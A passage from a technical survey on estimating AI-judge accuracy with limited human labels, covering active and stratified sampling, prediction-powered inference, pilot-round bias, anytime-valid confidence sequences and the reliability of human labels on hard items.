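This kind of selection did not transfer easily to generated answers. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, a different group, also Liu and colleagues, tried LURE with two measures of the surrogate's uncertainty. Neither beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks. When the surrogate was confident about a question that was hard for the tested model, the sampler was unlikely to select that question but gave it a very large weight if it did.

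Their own method instead divides the questions into five strata. The surrogate answers each question ten times, and the method groups the answers by meaning. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one stratum, and the method splits the rest into four by how much their answers vary. It gives somewhat more labels to strata with less agreement. With 70 labels, it cut the squared error by up to 28% compared with random sampling. On average, it needed 22.9% fewer labels for the same precision.

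Most of this gain probably comes from grouping the questions into strata. The allocation formula includes a large constant that keeps the allocation close to proportional, so a question in the least certain stratum is at most 1.67 times as likely to get a label as one in the most certain stratum.

Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Active Testing*, studied multiple-choice questions on medicine and science. Uncertainty is hard to compare between questions with different options, so they turned each question into a true-or-false statement. The statement said that the correct answer was the option the tested model, Llama 3.1 8B, considered second most likely. The model's probabilities for "true" and "false" then determined how likely the question was to be selected.

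The best selection rule gave a squared error about 40% lower than random sampling did, averaged over three datasets and over budgets from 5% to 50% of the questions. Selecting questions by the model's plain uncertainty was worse than random sampling overall, and on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, its error was 4.5 times as high.

The 40% figure is for the best of nine rules. An evaluator has to choose a rule before seeing the labels, and most of the nine would have made the estimate worse. Only two beat random sampling on average. It is also unclear why the best rule works. Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues say it gives less weight to questions on which the model is deceptively confident, but the formula they print gives those questions more weight.

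## What happens when the judge is confident and wrong?

Active sampling saves labels because people check fewer of the answers on which the judge seems reliable. If reliability is estimated from the judge's own confidence, the same model both scores the answers and determines which scores people check, so they check its most confident mistakes least often. Under random sampling, they would check those mistakes as often as any others.

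### Two hundred confident errors

In the example pool, the judge wrongly passes 200 of the easy answers. The active sampler gave every easy answer a 3.9% chance of a human label, so people would check about eight of the 200 on average. If the judge instead reported a separate confidence for each answer and was almost certain about these 200, the sampler would give each of them only a 0.5% chance, while the other answers would keep their earlier chances.

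A judge needs a stated confidence of only about 99.9% to produce such a low chance under the square-root rule from earlier, and only 99% under the cruder rule that samples in proportion to the stated chance of error.

The probability that nobody labels any of the 200 answers is 0.995 to the power of 200, or about 0.37. The estimate then counts 200 passes that people would have failed, so it is 2 points too high on average, and nothing in the data shows the error. The calculated standard error is also unusually small, at about 1.1 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 2.2 points either side of an estimate that averages 82%, and it contains the true 80% only slightly more than half the time.

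The other possible samples make up for this on average. Each labelled answer from the group gets a weight of 200 and so lowers the estimate by 2 points. If people label exactly one, which also has a probability of 0.37, the estimate is centred on 80%. If they label two, it is centred on 78%, and the 8% of samples with three or more give even lower estimates. The expected number of labelled answers from the group is one, so the estimator is unbiased.

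But an evaluator normally draws only one sample, and the estimates scatter much more widely than before. The variance contributed by the 200 answers rises from 0.5 to 4.0 squared points. This triples the total variance, from 1.7 to 5.2 squared points, and raises the standard error from 1.31 to 2.28 points. The 500 labels give only as much precision as about 307 randomly chosen ones, so the evaluator would have done better to ignore the judge. Over repeated samples, only about 84% of the nominal 95% intervals would contain the target.

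Discarding a label that catches one of these errors would bring the error back. An evaluator may be tempted to discard it as an outlier because that single label has moved the estimate by 2 points.

### Can a judge's confidence reveal its mistakes?

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes JEV, a judge that returns a verdict and a probability for each possible label, without written reasoning. To measure how well JEV's confidence reveals its mistakes, one can draw a wrong verdict and a right verdict at random and check how often the wrong one has the lower confidence. This happened 76% of the time in one test and 84% of the time on pairs of answers matched for style, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The paper also reports that on prose graded without a reference answer, every language model it tested as a judge performed close to chance but was still confident. Evaluators also need human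 labels most for this kind of answer.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 18 language models how likely their own labels were to be right on 37 social science annotation tasks. The models' stated confidence did not match their accuracy well. GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, did better than the average of all 18 on most tasks. Li and colleagues point out that a judge that is well calibrated on one kind of answer can become overconfident when the answers change.

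### Sending only the uncertain answers to people

Many pipelines accept the judge's verdict when its confidence is above a threshold and escalate the answer otherwise. *JEV-as-a-Judge* proposes such a rule, with a stronger AI judge deciding the uncertain cases. If people decide those cases instead, the inclusion probability π is 1 below the threshold and 0 above it.

If the rule never sends the judge's confident passes to people, no weighting can recover the errors among them. Suppose two pools of answers have identical judge scores, but people would pass every answer the judge confidently passes in the first pool and fail 200 of them in the second. The rule sends the same answers to people in both cases and they return the same labels, so any formula must give the same estimate for both pools, although their targets differ by 2 points.

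Suppose people label the 500 answers in the example pool on which the judge is least confident, all of them hard, and the evaluator accepts the judge's verdicts on the rest. People will correct about 150 wrong passes, which lowers the estimate from 86% to about 84.5%. The remaining error of 4.5 points is all bias, because the selection isn't random and repeating the procedure would give exactly the same figure. An evaluator might mistake that stability for precision.

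Escalation can still be a good way to improve individual verdicts. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* distinguishes this aim, called *selective prediction*, from estimating accuracy across a whole population of answers. When the aim is to estimate accuracy, a confidence rule determines which of the judge's mistakes the evaluator can observe.

Randomly checking some of the accepted answers allows an unbiased estimate. If people label the 400 least confident answers and a random 100 of the other 9,600, each of the 400 gets a weight of 1 and each of the 100 gets a weight of 96. If the 9,600 include 200 confident errors, the probability of missing all of them is about 0.12, compared with 1 without random checks. About 140 random checks would bring it below 0.05.

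A second AI judge is a poor substitute for these checks. Rao and Callison-Burch collected confident errors by a version of JEV and gave the same items to three more expensive language models. On 82 of the 83 items that all three judged, their median verdict matched JEV's wrong answer. Sending confident verdicts to these stronger judges would therefore have caught almost none of the mistakes.

### A comparison of three sampling rules

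Baumann and colleagues ran a large test of whether the choice of sampling rule matters in practice. They use "LLM hacking" to mean reaching a wrong scientific conclusion, by accident or on purpose, because of how a researcher set up the language model that labelled the data. They tested 2,361 hypotheses of the kind social scientists study, such as whether British Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each, they checked whether a regression on the models' labels led to the same conclusion as a regression on human labels.

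They then added between 25 and 1,000 human labels, choosing the texts to label in one of three ways. Random sampling gave every text the same chance of being chosen. Low-confidence sampling chose the texts for which the model stated the lowest confidence. Active sampling used the error model of Gligorić and colleagues, with 10% uniform sampling mixed in.

The three rules led to wrong conclusions about equally often, both when the regression used only the human labels and when the human labels replaced the model's labels on the selected texts without further correction. How the researchers used the labels mattered far more. Without a correction, combining human and model labels produced a false positive for 30% to 38% of the hypotheses with no real effect, compared with a nominal rate of 5%. Gligorić and colleagues' full method, which adds a weighted correction, brought the rate down to about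 5% with as few as 100 human labels, but the corrected regressions missed many more real effects.

These results don't show that low-confidence sampling is safe for estimating an average. The study measured whether two groups of texts differ significantly, and a bias that affects both groups equally can leave that result unchanged. In the example pool, people pass only 40% of the hard answers. A plain average of human labels on those answers would miss the 80% target by 40 points, even if it ranked two models correctly. Poor calibration may also help explain the small differences, because choosing texts by a confidence score that carries little information is much like choosing them at random.

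The corrected version of low-confidence sampling does not cleanly test strict escalation either, because the correction requires every text to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. The paper's appendix therefore gives each text a selection probability that rises as the stated confidence falls and includes a small uniform part.

### How overconfidence wastes labels

Liu and colleagues give an example from the evaluation of question-answering systems. Their largest loss from score-guided allocation, the 71.7% increase in squared error, came from a system called Post + reranking. The top score stratum held 100 of the system's 1,000 answers. Their automatic scores were almost all close to 1, which implied that nearly every answer would pass, but people passed only 77. The allocation rule treated the stratum as almost settled and cut its quota from 25 labels to five.

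This stratum contributes about 0.5 squared points to the squared error of the overall pass rate with 25 labels, and 3.4 with five. Five labels would also often miss the problem. If 77 of 100 answers pass, five drawn at random will all pass about 26% of the time. The human labels would then seem to confirm the automatic scores, even though the stratum inflated the estimated overall pass rate by 2.3 points.

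To test whether overconfidence causes such losses more generally, Liu and colleagues changed the judges' probabilities by raising each one to the power of 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Setting T to 0.5 sharpens the probabilities, so that 0.8 becomes 0.94, and setting it to 2 softens them, so that 0.8 becomes 0.67. The strata, human labels and estimator stayed the same, and only the number of labels per stratum changed.

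Sharpening increased the squared error in 26 of 27 pairings of a dataset with a judge or system, and softening reduced it in 20. The pairings share data, so they are not 27 independent tests, but the results lean strongly in one direction.

Softening may have helped mainly by moving the allocation closer to one proportional to stratum size, as it did in 25 of the 27 configurations. More accurate probabilities don't always explain the improvement, since in one configuration the squared error fell even though the scores became worse calibrated. An evaluator who doesn't know how well calibrated a judge is can soften its probabilities as a precaution before using them to allocate labels.

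### Giving every answer a reasonable chance

The simplest protection is a *floor*, a minimum value for π. Another is to mix the active probabilities with uniform ones. With equal parts of each, a confident error in the example has a chance of

π = 0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 5% = 2.75%

The probability that nobody labels any of the 200 is then 0.9725 to the power of 200, or about 0.004, compared with 0.37 before.

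The table shows how each protection affects the example pool. The last column gives the standard error if the judge is not overconfident about the 200 answers, so that they have the same chance of being selected as the other easy ones.

| Sampling rule | Chance of a label for each confident error | Chance that people label none of the 200 | Standard error | Standard error without overconfidence |
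|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active only | 0.5% | 0.37 | 2.28 points | 1.31 points |
| Active with a 2% floor | 2% | 0.02 | 1.49 | 1.31 |
| Half active, half uniform | 2.75% | 0.004 | 1.44 | 1.34 |
| Uniform only | 5% | 0.00004 | 1.44 | 1.44 |

The equal mix loses very little when the judge's confidence is sound and does as well as uniform sampling when it isn't. The floor looks almost as good, but the table doesn't count the labels the floor would take from other answers. If the judge were nearly certain about 5,000 answers, a 2% floor would use 100 of the 500 labels on them instead of 25.

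A small uniform part may not be enough. The 10% share that Baumann and colleagues used would guarantee each answer in this pool only a 0.5% chance (0.1 × 5%) of being selected. At that rate, people miss all 200 errors in more than a third of samples.

### Choosing the mix from the data

The robust method of Li and colleagues chooses the mix from the data instead of fixing it in advance. Let s be the share of uniform sampling, from 0 for purely active to 1 for purely uniform. They consider several ways of moving between the two, including a linear and a geometric mix:

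linear: π(s) = (1 − s) × π(active) + s × π(uniform)

geometric: π(s) is proportional to π(active)^(1 − s) × π(uniform)^s

The part of the variance that depends on sampling is the average of e²/π(s), where e² is the judge's expected squared error on an answer. The evaluator doesn't know e², so a model estimates it from past data or a first batch of human labels. The evaluator then tries many values of s numerically and keeps the one with the lowest estimated variance.

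This works badly if the same error estimates have already determined the active probabilities. If π(active) is proportional to the estimated error, it is by definition the best allocation for those estimates, so the search always returns s = 0 and the evaluator is back to pure active sampling.

Li and colleagues therefore allow for mistakes in the estimates. They add an unknown amount ε to each answer's estimated squared error and choose the s that gives the best result in the worst case:

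choose s to minimise the largest possible average of (estimated e² + ε)/π(s)

The worst case ranges over all sets of ε whose squares add up to at most c². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest possible average is

(1/N) × [Σ (estimated e²)/π(s) + c × √(Σ 1/π(s)²)]

The second term penalizes small probabilities. An answer with a π of 0.5% adds 40,000 to the sum under the square root, while one with a π of 5% adds 400. The penalty is smallest when all probabilities are equal, so a larger c pushes the sampling toward uniform. Li and colleagues choose c by cross-validation, trying different values on held-out parts of the labelled data.

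In large samples, mixing active and uniform sampling provably gives an estimate with variance no higher than either method alone, provided that the chosen mixing weight s approaches the best one as the data accumulate. If the best s is unique and lies strictly between 0 and 1, the mix has lower variance than both. The proof assumes that the error estimates become accurate. For small samples and poor error estimates, the support for the method comes from experiments.

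In the first of these, the researchers used a Pew Research Center survey from after the 2020 election to estimate how many people approved of Joe Biden's political messaging. A neural network predicted each person's answer from demographic data. When the network had little training data, active sampling was less precise than uniform sampling, and its results varied much more between trials. The robust method outperformed both. A further test varied the size of the first batch of labels, which was used to estimate the errors. With a small batch, active sampling again did worse than uniform sampling, and the robust method stayed close to uniform. As the batch grew, the robust method shifted toward active sampling. It was never worse than either alternative, even though the first batch counted toward the budget.

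The most relevant tests used GPT-4o's labels and stated confidence on three tasks: the political leaning of news articles, the politeness of online requests and misinformation in headlines. Choosing labels to check with probability proportional to one minus the stated confidence often gave wide confidence intervals, because overconfident labels had very little chance of being checked. The robust method was almost never worse than uniform or active sampling, and was sometimes much better than both.

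An evaluator still has to decide how much error to allow for, and Li and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen set of possible mistakes can leave the sampling too close to uniform or too far from it. The first batch can also miss the confident errors. In the example pool, the 200 errors make up 2% of the answers, so 50 randomly chosen labels would have a 36% chance of including none of them. Neither the error estimates nor the cross-validation would then show the problem.

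Of the three mixes that Li and colleagues compared on the election survey, the geometric mix was the most precise, and they recommend it as the default. But it protects less against very small probabilities than a linear mix with the same s, because it lacks the linear mix's guarantee that every item's chance of selection is at least s times the uniform rate. In the example pool, an equal geometric mix would give each confident error about a 1.6% chance of being selected, and people would miss all 200 about 4% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the linear mix.

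### Does the active part earn its place?

Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, tested how much active sampling is worth keeping if uniform sampling provides the protection. They reran Zrnic and Candès's published code on the same election survey, changing only the share of uniform sampling, which is one half by default. Purely uniform sampling gave slightly narrower confidence intervals than the default. On politeness ratings, wine reviews and an artificial dataset, its intervals were similar in width to the default's and often narrower.

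In the example pool, by contrast, this default mix made 500 labels worth 927 when the error rates were known, compared with 777 for uniform sampling. (The active part of this mix is proportional to the error rate itself. The half-and-half mix in the table above uses the square root and makes 500 labels worth about 894.) The results may differ because a real pipeline has to estimate those error rates. Sfyraki and Wang consider this explanation but suspect that it is incomplete. They analysed rules that set the labelling rate from past data alone, and found that the best such rule quickly settles on a constant rate equal to the budget. Past errors therefore don't help to decide when to label, unless the evaluator connects them to features of the current item. The judge's confidence is meant to make this connection, but their theory doesn't cover rules that do so, and it therefore cannot explain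 why confidence added so little in their experiments.

In a second set of experiments, the constant-rate rule and the half-and-half mix performed about equally well, and both beat a uniform baseline that never updated its prediction model. Both methods retrained their models as labels arrived. One of them soon labelled at a constant rate, so most of the gain probably came from better predictions rather than better selection.

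The budgets for these datasets were 15% to 40% of the items, and the predictions came from small statistical models, some of which used a language model's rating as an input. Li and colleagues did find gains over uniform sampling on the same election survey, using a mix of active and uniform sampling tuned to the data. The two results are compatible because a tuned mix can use active sampling only where it helps. An evaluator without enough labels to tune the mix has little reason to make it less than half uniform, and fully uniform sampling may work almost as well.

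## Which biases come from adapting the sample and reusing its labels?

An evaluator can use a pilot to find where the judge errs and then collect the remaining labels where they are most useful. But the pilot can bias the estimate if the labels that determine how many more to collect also enter the final average in the ordinary way. This can happen even if every label is correct and the pilot answers are a random sample.

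### How a lucky pilot biases the estimate

Suppose a stratum has 1,000 answers, of which people would pass 80%. An evaluator has people label five of them as a pilot. If the five labels differ, the stratum seems uncertain and gets 20 more labels. If all five agree, it seems settled and gets only two more. The evaluator then averages all the stratum's labels.

All five pilot answers pass about 33% of the time. When they do, the stratum gets two more labels, and the seven labels average about 94%. When the pilot labels differ, the 25 labels average about 78%, which is slightly too low because every pilot in this group includes at least one failure. Over many repetitions the estimate averages 83.4%, or 3.4 points too high.

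If the stratum always got 20 more labels, estimates that began with a lucky pilot would average 84%, and the average across both groups would be 80%. Cutting the quota after a lucky pilot pushes the overall average above 80%, because later labels no longer dilute the lucky ones.

The bias exaggerates whichever verdict is more common. If people passed only 20% of the stratum, the same rule would give 16.6% on average. Errors in high-scoring and low-scoring strata can therefore partly cancel, but a good model scores above 50% in most strata, so its overall score will tend to be too high.

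### Three ways to combine the two rounds

In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu and colleagues tested pilots on the datasets described earlier. The pilot used a fifth of the labels, which on AttributedQA meant five in each of ten strata. They then set *learned quotas* for the second round based on how much the gap between the human label and the judge's score varied within each stratum's pilot. If the gap did not vary in one or more strata, they ignored the pilot results and allocated the remaining labels by stratum size.

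Suppose a stratum has S answers. The pilot labels m of them, with an average of A, and the second round labels k more, with an average of B. The researchers compared three estimates of the stratum's average:

pooled = (m × A + k × B) / (m + k)

completion = (m × A + (S − m) × B) / S

composite = w × A + (1 − w) × completion

The *pooled* estimate gives every label the same weight, as in the example above. The *completion* estimate uses each pilot label only for the answer it belongs to, and uses the second-round average for all the other answers. It is unbiased because the second round is a random sample of those other answers, however many it includes. However, it makes little use of the pilot, and its squared error was about 19% higher than that of an ordinary stratified mean even when the quotas were proportional to size.

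The *composite* estimate gives the pilot more influence, with a weight w that the evaluator fixes before seeing any labels. If n is the number of labels the stratum would get under proportional allocation, the weight is

w = m(S − n) / (n(S − m))

With proportional quotas, this makes the composite equal to the plain average of all the labels. In the example, n is 25 and w is about 0.2. After a lucky pilot, the composite averages 84%, as it would with a fixed quota, so the bias disappears. But two labels now determine about 80% of the estimate, so it is very noisy.

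With learned quotas, the pooled estimate had a lower squared error than the ordinary stratified mean for 14 of the 19 AttributedQA systems. The composite did so for one system and the completion estimate for none. The pooled estimate was the most accurate despite a bias of up to 1.83 points. That bias is large compared with the sampling error, since the ordinary stratified mean has a standard error of about 2 points for the best of these systems.

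The pooled estimate's success does not mean that the pilot was useful. Liu and colleagues also set the second-round quotas from the judge's scores alone, before collecting any labels. Pooling the labels was then unbiased, and the squared error was lower than with learned quotas for all 19 systems. On the preference datasets, learned quotas with pooling raised the squared error by 4% to 60% compared with the ordinary stratified mean. The only exception was HelpSteer3 with the Qwen judge, where some stratum always showed no variation and the rule never used the pilot.

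They then softened the learned quotas by averaging them with one of the other two sets. The table compares the results on AttributedQA with those for quotas based on scores alone.

| Second-round quotas | Estimate | Systems with a lower squared error than the first row | Coverage of nominal 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | Pooled | – | 93.8–95.1% |
| Learned | Pooled | 0 of 19 | 75.2–91.2% |
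| Learned | Composite | 0 of 19 | 85.0–93.0% |
| Half learned, half proportional | Pooled | 8 of 19 | 92.2–94.0% |
| Half learned, half scores only | Pooled | 17 of 19 | 88.1–93.5% |

The last mixture reduced squared error by a median of 7%, but its intervals still missed the target too often. On the preference datasets, it helped in only one of eight comparisons. Fixing the quotas in advance therefore loses little accuracy and keeps coverage close to 95%.

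### Why unbiased estimates can still have bad intervals

The composite estimate and its variance estimate are both unbiased, but the nominal 95% intervals covered the target only 85% to 93% of the time. When Liu and colleagues used the true variances instead of the estimated ones, coverage rose to between 94% and 95.2%, so the low coverage came from the width of the intervals.

The variance estimates were right on average but usually too small. Their median was 55% to 75% of the true variance, depending on the system, and 27% to 46% of runs gave less than half of it. Occasional very large estimates raised the average. Many intervals based on these estimates are therefore too narrow, and the few that are far too wide do not compensate for them.

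In the example, the two further labels after a lucky pilot agree with each other 68% of the time. When they do, neither round shows any variation, so the formula adds nothing for this stratum, although its true uncertainty is unusually large.

The pooled estimate is also biased. Using the true variance raised its coverage from 75–91% to 87–95%, and subtracting the measured bias brought coverage to about 95% for every system. An evaluator cannot make either correction in practice, because both require human labels for the whole pool.

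### Stopping when the interval looks narrow enough

Ordinary confidence intervals can contain the true value less often than stated if the evaluator stops labeling as soon as the interval is narrow enough. Suppose people would pass 90% of a model's answers, and the evaluator starts checking the interval after 20 random labels. About 12% of the time, all 20 answers pass. The usual formula then gives a standard error of zero, so the evaluator stops with an interval that contains only 100%.

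Stopping once the interval lies entirely above or below a threshold is also risky. With five evenly spaced checks, at least one of the five intervals will miss the true value about 14% of the time, and with unlimited checks, an interval will eventually miss it.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* solves this with a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value. Answers arrive one at a time, and cheap AI judges score each one. A model uses the labels collected so far to predict the human label and its standard deviation. The method sends the answer to a person with a probability proportional to that standard deviation, subject to a minimum and scaled to match the planned labelling rate. The first 30 or so labels come from uniform sampling.

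The intervals come from an imaginary bet against each candidate value μ for the true average. The gambler starts with one unit of money. Let x be an answer's contribution to the active estimate, which is the predicted label plus the correction, weighted by 1/π, if a person labels the answer. After each answer, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + β × (x − μ)

where β is a stake small enough to keep the money positive. If μ is the true average, x − μ averages zero, so the game is fair and the gambler's expected wealth stays at one unit. By a result known as Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20. If μ is wrong, a stake with the right sign makes money over time. The method averages the wealth over many stakes, and the interval contains every μ against which the gambler has not yet reached 20 units. (The actual method also rescales each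 bet using past data.)

The guarantee holds for biased judges and for any stopping rule, but it assumes that the answers come independently from a population that does not change. In more than 95% of 500 simulated runs with 10,000 answers each, the intervals contained the true value throughout the stream.

This freedom makes the intervals wider. After about 2,000 labels, the average interval was 5.4 points wide. An interval calculated only once, at the end, was 3.4 points wide with about 2,000 labels and 4.9 points wide with about 1,000. An evaluator who can commit to a sample size in advance would therefore need fewer than half as many labels to get the same width.

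The method did better than other methods for anytime-valid intervals. One test on Chatbot Arena estimated how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with human voters, with GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the cheap judges. The method needed about 870 human labels to get an interval 10 points wide, compared with 1,100 for robust active inference with the same kind of betting intervals. At this width, the saving was 15% on the political leaning of news articles and 17% on misinformation in headlines.

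In the simulations, active selection accounted for only part of the gain. Choosing answers by the predicted standard deviation required about 10% fewer labels than uniform sampling. Choosing them by the judges' own uncertainty did about as well as uniform sampling, and choosing by the judges' disagreement did clearly worse.

Sfyraki and Wang prove a different bound on the error of active inference that also holds at every point in the stream, but they divide the running total by the planned number of answers instead of the number seen so far. Halfway through, the estimate is therefore about half the true average, and the bound is too wide to support stopping early.

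### Using the same labels to tune and to correct the judge

Rewriting a judge's prompt to match the labels makes the correction too small, as an earlier section explained, and so does merely choosing among prompts. Suppose an evaluator tries ten prompts that all give the judge a 6-point bias on the example pool, and keeps the one with the smallest average error on 500 random labels. Each measured average has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If the sampling errors were independent across prompts, the chosen prompt's measured bias would average only 3.9 points, and the corrected estimate would be about 82% instead of 80%. Real prompts make many of their mistakes on the same answers, so the effect would usually be smaller.

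*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) counts even informal changes, such as looking through the disagreements and adjusting the prompt, as a form of cheating. In the extreme case, the judge ends up agreeing with every human label, so PPI makes no correction and treats the judge as perfect. When agreement is perfect, Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to the labelled set, one on which the judge is slightly too generous and one on which it is slightly too strict. These items leave the estimated bias at zero but stop PPI from assuming that the judge makes no errors.

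Some reuse does little harm. Liu and colleagues fitted several curves that convert the judge's scores into expected human labels, then used the same labels for the correction. On the preference datasets, with 162 to 717 labels, nominal 95% intervals covered the target 94.5% to 95.5% of the time with a straight line and 92.4% to 94.7% of the time with the most flexible curve. A straight line has too few parameters to closely fit the noise in a sample this large, but a person rewriting a prompt can fit the labels much more closely.

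The safest remedy is *sample splitting*, in which the evaluator tunes the judge on one set of labels and corrects it with another. If 100 of 500 labels go to tuning, the standard error of the corrected estimate rises by about 12%, unless the tuning improves the judge enough to offset this. An evaluator can avoid this increase by tuning on labels left over from an earlier project.

*Cross-fitting* uses every label for both fitting and correction, but never uses a label to correct a score it helped produce. The evaluator divides the 500 labels into five parts, fits the calibration curve on four and uses the fifth to correct the resulting scores. The evaluator repeats this with each part held out in turn and averages the five estimates. This requires five fits, each on 400 labels. Cross-fitting suits automatic steps such as fitting a curve or an error model. It doesn't suit manual prompt editing,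 because the person would have to forget what they saw in the other rounds. When labels arrive one at a time, the evaluator doesn't need to split them if the prediction for each answer uses only earlier labels, as in the betting method.

### Budgets that hold only on average

Using coin flips to decide which items to label controls only the expected number of labels. On AttributedQA, robust active inference exceeded its planned 250 labels in about 48% of runs, so an evaluator who could afford only 250 would have run out of money during those runs.

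Stopping when the money runs out causes another bias, because the remaining answers had no chance of being labeled and keep the judge's uncorrected scores. In the example pool, with 500 labels planned, an evaluator who stops at exactly 500 loses about nine labels on average. This leaves about 0.1 points of the judge's 6-point bias uncorrected if the answers are in random order, and almost 0.3 points if the hard answers come last.

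One version of active inference avoids this by putting the answers in random order and stopping before the first label that would exceed its limit. It calculates the estimate only from the answers it has reached, discarding the judge's scores for the rest. With a limit of 250 labels, it used about 245 on average.

Another approach adjusts the probabilities as labels are collected. Sfyraki and Wang describe the rule that Zrnic and Candès use when answers arrive one at a time. Before each answer, the rule compares the number of labels used so far with the number planned by that point. If more have been used than planned, the rule lowers the chance of a label, and the estimate uses this lower chance in its weights. Because the rule mixes in some uniform sampling to keep the chance above zero, the total number of labels can still exceed the limit. Fixed quotas per stratum, or the fixed-size sampling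 described earlier, enforce the limit exactly.

### What happens with very few labels

When labels are scarce, PPI++ can estimate the weight λ badly. If 15 answers are drawn at random from the example pool and labeled, there is a 10% chance that the judge passes all 15, which leaves no fails to compare with its passes. There is a 25% chance that it fails only one, in which case that answer's human label largely determines λ.

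Eyre and Madras (2025), in *Regression for the Mean*, found that PPI can do worse than human labels alone when labels are very scarce. They recommend a penalty that keeps the weight λ from becoming too large. Arawjo uses a related method in *evalstats*, a software package for small evaluations. It estimates how uncertain λ is and shrinks λ more when the uncertainty is greater, so the shrinkage fades as labels accumulate. When the judge is very good, this method slightly lowers the chance of detecting real differences.

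The package does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels per model or condition, and Arawjo recommends at least 30. Even with 30, the judge adds little. Combining 30 human labels with 300 judge scores gives about the same precision as 47 human labels if the squared correlation between judge and human scores is 0.4.

The usual formula for an interval also fails in small samples. Arawjo simulated pass-or-fail scores with many different pass rates, using random samples and no judge. The formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 69% of the time with 15 labels and 91% of the time with 100. The basic *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, did no better. Both methods give an interval of zero width when all the labels agree, which happens 46% of the time with 15 labels and a true pass rate of 95%.

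The *Wilson interval* avoids this because it calculates the sampling error from each candidate pass rate instead of the observed one. With 15 labels, it covered the true value about 96% of the time. Arawjo recommends it for single pass rates. Arawjo also tested corrected versions of the package's intervals in more than 700,000 simulated analyses, with and without a judge, and coverage stayed close to 95%. But the evaluator must choose the answers to label at random, so these results do not support active sampling with so few labels.

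Confidence intervals again cover the target too rarely when a small sample is divided among many strata. Liu and colleagues spread 100 labels for one AttributedQA system over ten strata according to the judge's scores. Their nominal 95% intervals covered the target only 85.5% of the time, although the quotas were fixed in advance. They suggest merging strata that have very few labels or giving them more labels, then checking the coverage again.

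## Are human labels reliable on the answers that get selected?

The calculations so far treat every human label as correct. But an active sampler sends people more of the answers on which the judge is unsure, and people often find the same answers difficult. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked crowdworkers to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini for factual accuracy. The workers' majority vote matched more careful reference labels on 80.6% of all the sentences, but on only 71.3% of the 280 sentences where an AI fact-checker was least confident.

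### Ignorance and disagreement

An AI judge's score can be uncertain because the judge lacks information that people have (*epistemic* uncertainty) or because people themselves disagree about the answer (*aleatoric* uncertainty). Collecting more human labels reduces the first kind of uncertainty but not the second.

Suppose all raters agree on one group of answers, but the judge is wrong on 30% of them. In a second group, the answers are disputed: 70% of raters would pass each one, and the judge passes every answer. In both groups, a single human label has a 30% chance of contradicting the judge, so the square-root rule from earlier gives both groups the same π.

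This is correct if the target is the average rating from a randomly chosen rater. A disputed answer then counts as 0.7 in the target, and a label from a random rater averages 0.7, so the estimate stays unbiased. If a share s of raters would pass an answer, then

expected (H − G)² = (s − G)² + s(1 − s)

The last term is the disagreement, which adds to the variance just as the judge's errors do. If the evaluator collected only a few of these noisy labels, each would get a large weight.

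If the target is an expert consensus, such as a majority verdict, every disputed answer in this example should pass. The judge correctly passes them all, but single human labels average only 0.7. If these answers make up 10% of the pool, the corrected estimate will be 3 points too low, because weighting each dissenting label by 1/π extends the error to the whole group. Random sampling would give the same bias.

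Active sampling does increase the effect of raters' careless mistakes on the estimate. Suppose the judge is right and almost certain about 5,000 answers in the example pool, so each has a π of 0.5%, and raters accidentally mislabel 2% of them. Each mistake moves the estimate by 2 points. Together, the mistakes add 2 squared points to the variance, compared with 0.2 if π were 5%.

### Telling the two apart

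Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, proposes a way to separate ignorance from disagreement. The judge predicts how a large group of experts would divide over an item. The method treats this prediction as a number of imaginary labels, λ, and adds the real labels collected so far. A regression on existing labels sets λ, which measures how far to trust the judge on that item, using features such as the item's similarity to labelled ones. The uncertainty about the next label is then the sum of two parts:

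total uncertainty = expected disagreement among experts + information the next label would give about their split

Suppose the judge predicts an even split and λ is 5, so its prediction counts as five labels. If ten real labels then divide evenly, the evidence grows to 15 labels, but the prediction and the total uncertainty stay the same. Ranking by total uncertainty therefore gives the item the same score as before, although under Lail's formula one more label would now reduce the expected squared error only about a seventh as much.

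Lail first tested the method on 500 imaginary three-sided dice with known biases. GPT-5.6 Terra read a description of each die and predicted how 100 rolls would divide among the sides, with up to ten actual rolls serving as labels. The estimate of ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the prediction's true error and only 0.08 with the true "disagreement", meaning how evenly the die's rolls divide. The estimate of disagreement had a correlation of −0.12 with the error and 0.45 with the true disagreement. The judge's stated confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy, averaging 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information about the die and 15 when the description allowed almost perfect predictions.

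The second test used ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. Every item started with zero to ten visible labels, and each rule chose a tenth of the items for further labelling. Lail added up the differences between the predicted and actual label shares, and measured how much the new labels reduced this total error. Choosing by ignorance reduced it by 15.0, compared with 8.2 for total uncertainty and 8.3 for random choice.

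However, choosing the items with the fewest labels removed 14.3 units, which was not distinguishable from the result of Lail's method in this data. The fitted λ was close to five for nearly every item, so the method mostly followed the label counts. Lail's planned main comparison, which used a slightly different measure of ignorance, was inconclusive. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the method can find the items a judge knows least about when label counts are equal.

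Lail's aim also differs from estimating an average. Labels on a disputed item may barely improve the predicted split, but an evaluator who wants the average rating a random rater would give still needs some labels on such items to check for judge bias.

### Correcting the human labels

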